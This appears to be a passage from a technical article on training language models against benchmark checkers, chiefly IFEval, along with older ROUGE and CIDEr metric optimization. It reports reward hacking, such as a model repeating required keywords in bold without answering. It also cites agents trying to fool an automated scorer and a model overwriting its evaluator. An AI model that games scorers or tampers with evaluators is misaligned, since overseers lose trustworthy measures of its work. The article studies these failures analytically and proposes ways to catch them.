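Training with the higher limit teaches long solutions, which score zero on a benchmark with the lower one. If the benchmark has the higher limit, training with the lower one loses 15 points. The stricter limit is again the safer mistake, but the table doesn't show its effect on hard problems. If a problem needs 6,000 tokens, every attempt under the lower limit fails and the policy never learns to solve it.

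Masking makes a mismatch harder to notice, because the training reward no longer falls when outputs get too long. A team can check for a mismatch by recording how many outputs reach the limit and scoring the results with those outputs counted as all right, then as all wrong. Even when Chaudhry counted every cut-off output from rejection-sampling fine-tuning as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the ordinary problems. On the harder problems, too many outputs reached the limit for Chaudhry to draw a conclusion.

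## Training on the benchmark's own checkers: instruction following

If the benchmark's own checker computes the reward, training and evaluation treat formats, blanks and accepted answers the same way. Instruction following is a good test of this approach because its best-known benchmark, IFEval, scores answers with short programs that anyone can run during training. However, the model may learn the benchmark's particular constraints instead of the general skill, and it may neglect whatever the checkers don't measure. In principle, it may also learn to manipulate the scorer itself.

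### How IFEval checks an answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses 25 types of instruction that a program can verify. Some set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require certain keywords, a particular language, all capital letters, valid JSON, or no commas. The team created 541 prompts by adding one to three such instructions to ordinary requests and editing the results by hand.

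One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in fewer than 487 words. A model answered "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876". The checking function counts 11 words, so the answer passes. It does not check the name, place or date, so "I don't know" would also pass.

The strict score applies each checking function to the unaltered output, which can produce false negatives. A model asked to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text then break the match. The loose score also applies the function to seven altered versions of the output, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. An instruction counts as followed if any version passes, which can produce false positives. If the limit is 50 words and the model writes 55,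 ten of them in the first line, the version without that line has 45 words and passes.

IFEval reports the share of instructions followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. In the first tests, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule, or 79.3% under the loose one.

### Turning the checkers into a reward

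Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones. They took requests from the Tulu 3 training data, added up to six constraints to each, and avoided contradictory combinations. They then trained with GRPO, using 16 outputs per prompt in the main setup. Each output's reward was a weighted sum of the constraints it met. With equal weights, this matches the share of instructions followed. Unlike the stricter per-prompt score, it gives partial credit to an output that meets two of three constraints.

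To test whether the skill carries over, the team also built IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 other constraints. One requires two statements for every question, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. The table gives the scores before and after training. The team didn't score the base models before training because those models lacked a chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
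| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

### Fit to familiar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues say that most models overfit IFEval, because leading models score above 80% on it but below 50% on IFBench. The gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because they chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Even a model that wasn't trained specifically for IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench.

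Their training experiments provide better evidence. In one, they trained models on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers. For example, the maximum number of sentences allowed ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range, so part of what a model learns is specific to the values it trained on.

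In another experiment, the team used the same prompts and checkers to train one copy of the Tulu model with GRPO and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). Most of the benefit of training directly on the checkers was thus limited to the kinds of constraint those checkers covered.

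Even so, some of the gains in the table are broader. IFBench scores rose by 15 to 28 points for the three models that were also scored before training. The training and test constraints overlap slightly, since both lists include placing a keyword at a given word position in a given sentence, and several others are very similar. One shared constraint out of 58 can't account for gains this large, though the similar ones may have helped.

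After training, the Tulu model, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, scores 4 points higher on IFEval than the version trained directly from that base, but 9.5 points lower on IFBench. A team that compared the two only on IFEval would therefore choose the model that does worse on new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the other model's higher IFBench score to the reasoning that they had base models write before answering.

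The training prompts can be more varied and more difficult than the benchmark's, even when the checkers match it exactly. IFEval has at most three constraints per prompt and IFBench at most two, yet training with up to five or six gave better scores on both. Training with a wider range of numbers than the test's did as well as training with the exact range, and often better.

### What the checkers leave out

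In one example from the trained models, the prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, four given keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The model repeated the required words in bold and did no calculation, which satisfies every checker if the words are repeated enough times.

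On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests, the Tulu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after training. Its mathematics score on GSM8K fell only from 84.3 to 83.2, so training mostly damaged the quality of its open-ended answers.

The team also had GPT-4.1 rate how well the outputs answered the IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed. It rated the outputs from before training higher on both benchmarks. This result is harder to interpret, because obeying a constraint can make any answer worse. A summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet will read oddly however well it is written, and the judge's prompt didn't include that rule.

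To protect quality, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model's rating of how well an answer responds to the whole prompt. If an answer meets at least one constraint, the reward rises by 1 when the rating is above 7, roughly the average, and falls by 0.5 otherwise. An answer that meets no constraint gets no quality adjustment. Here is the effect on a prompt with three constraints, each worth 1 point.

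| Output | Checkers only | With the quality term | IFEval score for the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer, meets all three | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Poor answer, meets all three | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Good answer, meets two | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Poor answer, meets two | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Good answer, meets none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new reward ranks a good answer that misses one constraint above a poor one that meets them all. This makes sense for users but conflicts with IFEval's per-prompt score, so some loss on the benchmark was predictable.

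| Tulu model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The quality term recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but the model lost more than half of its gain on IFEval and about three quarters of its gain on IFBench, though the paper describes the instruction-following scores as slightly lower. The reward model may not have caused all of this drop. The run with the quality term used fewer steps (1,100) and fewer outputs per prompt (eight) than the main setup, and the GRPO run in the comparison with DPO reached only 30.6 on IFBench without any quality term.

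Another option is to change the benchmark. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric language models, uses an IFEval-style test that gives zero to any output that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. The flower-shop answer would fail this test. A reward that copied this rule would discourage such answers, but it would require a reliable way to detect incoherence, which is harder than counting words.

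### An older case: summaries and captions

Long before RLVR, researchers trained models directly on benchmark metrics such as ROUGE and CIDEr. ROUGE measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary, and CIDEr compares an image caption with several captions written by people. In 2016, *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues) introduced a simple way to use such metrics as rewards. The model generates one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding. Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scores higher than the greedy one and less likely if it scores lower.

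Their results are strong evidence that training on a metric raises that metric. They first trained one of their captioning models only to imitate human captions. The table shows how many points each score changed after further training on different metrics.

| Training metric | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
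| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each metric rose most when it was the reward. Training on CIDEr raised all four (CIDEr itself from 90.9 to 106.3), while training on METEOR lowered the other three. On the official test server, a combination of four models trained on CIDEr scored 114.7, compared with 104.9 for the previous best system. Rennie and colleagues also thought the new captions were more accurate, but this was their impression from examples.

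Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) later repeated the method in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* and found that 46.4% of one model's captions ended in fragments, such as "a tall building with a clock tower with a". Removing these endings lowered the model's CIDEr score from 101.8 to 96.1. The model had scored 89.8 before reinforcement learning, so nearly half of its gain came from words that made the captions worse.

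Guo and colleagues then restricted the model to word sequences that occur in human captions, which eliminated the fragments. In 1,000 comparisons between models with a more advanced design, people preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, with 349 ties. The restricted model scored lower on CIDEr, 102.0 against 105.7.

The quality of summaries fell even more. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model on ROUGE-L, another only to imitate reference summaries, and a third on a mix of the two objectives. Five people rated each of 100 summaries per model on a scale from 1 to 10.

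| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score wrote by far the least readable summaries, often with broken sentences near the end. The mixture kept only about 40% of the ROUGE-L gain but received the best ratings from readers. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that ROUGE's faults are likely to grow when it is both the reward and the evaluation metric.

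But training on a metric doesn't always make the text worse. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017), human raters found captions from a model trained on CIDEr significantly more relevant than the baseline's. The model's training combined the reward with an imitation objective, like the successful mixture for summaries, and this may have prevented broken sentences.

A metric that agrees with human ratings can still be a bad reward. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) tried SPICE as a reward. SPICE compares the objects and relations that captions describe. It tracked human ratings of existing captions better than the older metrics, but training on it alone produced long, repetitive captions. The team concluded that a metric should give good captions high scores and should also reserve high scores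 for good captions, and SPICE met only the first condition. Human raters strongly preferred captions from a model trained on SPICE and CIDEr together to the same model's captions when it was trained on the usual metrics.

These older models were much smaller than current language models, and ROUGE and CIDEr measure overlap with references instead of compliance with a rule. The failures still closely resemble the list of bold keywords, since in each case the policy found text that the scorer rewards but readers dislike.

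### Attention to the scorer

A capable model might also investigate how its scorer works. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation tried to work out how the automated scorer operated and how to fool it. Many of these agents had impossible tasks.

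This is weak evidence about answer checkers. The agents were taking a test with powerful tools, and METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training. A model that only writes an answer and receives a verdict can't inspect or change its checker. It can learn which outputs earn a reward, as the flower-shop model did, without representing the scorer. The earlier experiment in which Phi-4-mini overwrote its evaluator is more relevant, but that model needed access to the evaluator's files. Neither case suggests that using the benchmark's checker as the reward makes a model focus more on the scorer than using a different checker would.

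### Catching the first two costs

A team can easily detect overfitting to particular constraints if it keeps some constraints out of training. IFBench provided such unseen constraints for models trained on IFEval's, but someone has to write new ones to test a model trained on IFBench's own constraints. Changing only the numbers in familiar constraints takes less work and is still a partial check, since performance dropped even with that change in the experiment with sentence limits.

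Evaluators need a second measure, one the reward doesn't include, to detect neglect of quality. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict scores on IFEval and IFBench, and adds FollowBench, where GPT-4o-mini judges constraints that a program can't check. *VerIF* (2025) trains with a language model as a verifier and tests on IFEval and four other instruction-following benchmarks. These tests cover more of what users ask for, but a judge that scores only the constraints could still overlook a poor answer to the main request.

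The second measure should also be independent of any judge used in training, since a policy can fit a particular judge. The Tulu model's score of 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2 may be slightly inflated because a reward model trained on preferences and the benchmark's judge could favor some of the same qualities. Human readers avoid that problem, and a team may not need many. The study of summaries detected its large drop in readability with 100 articles and five ratings of each summary.
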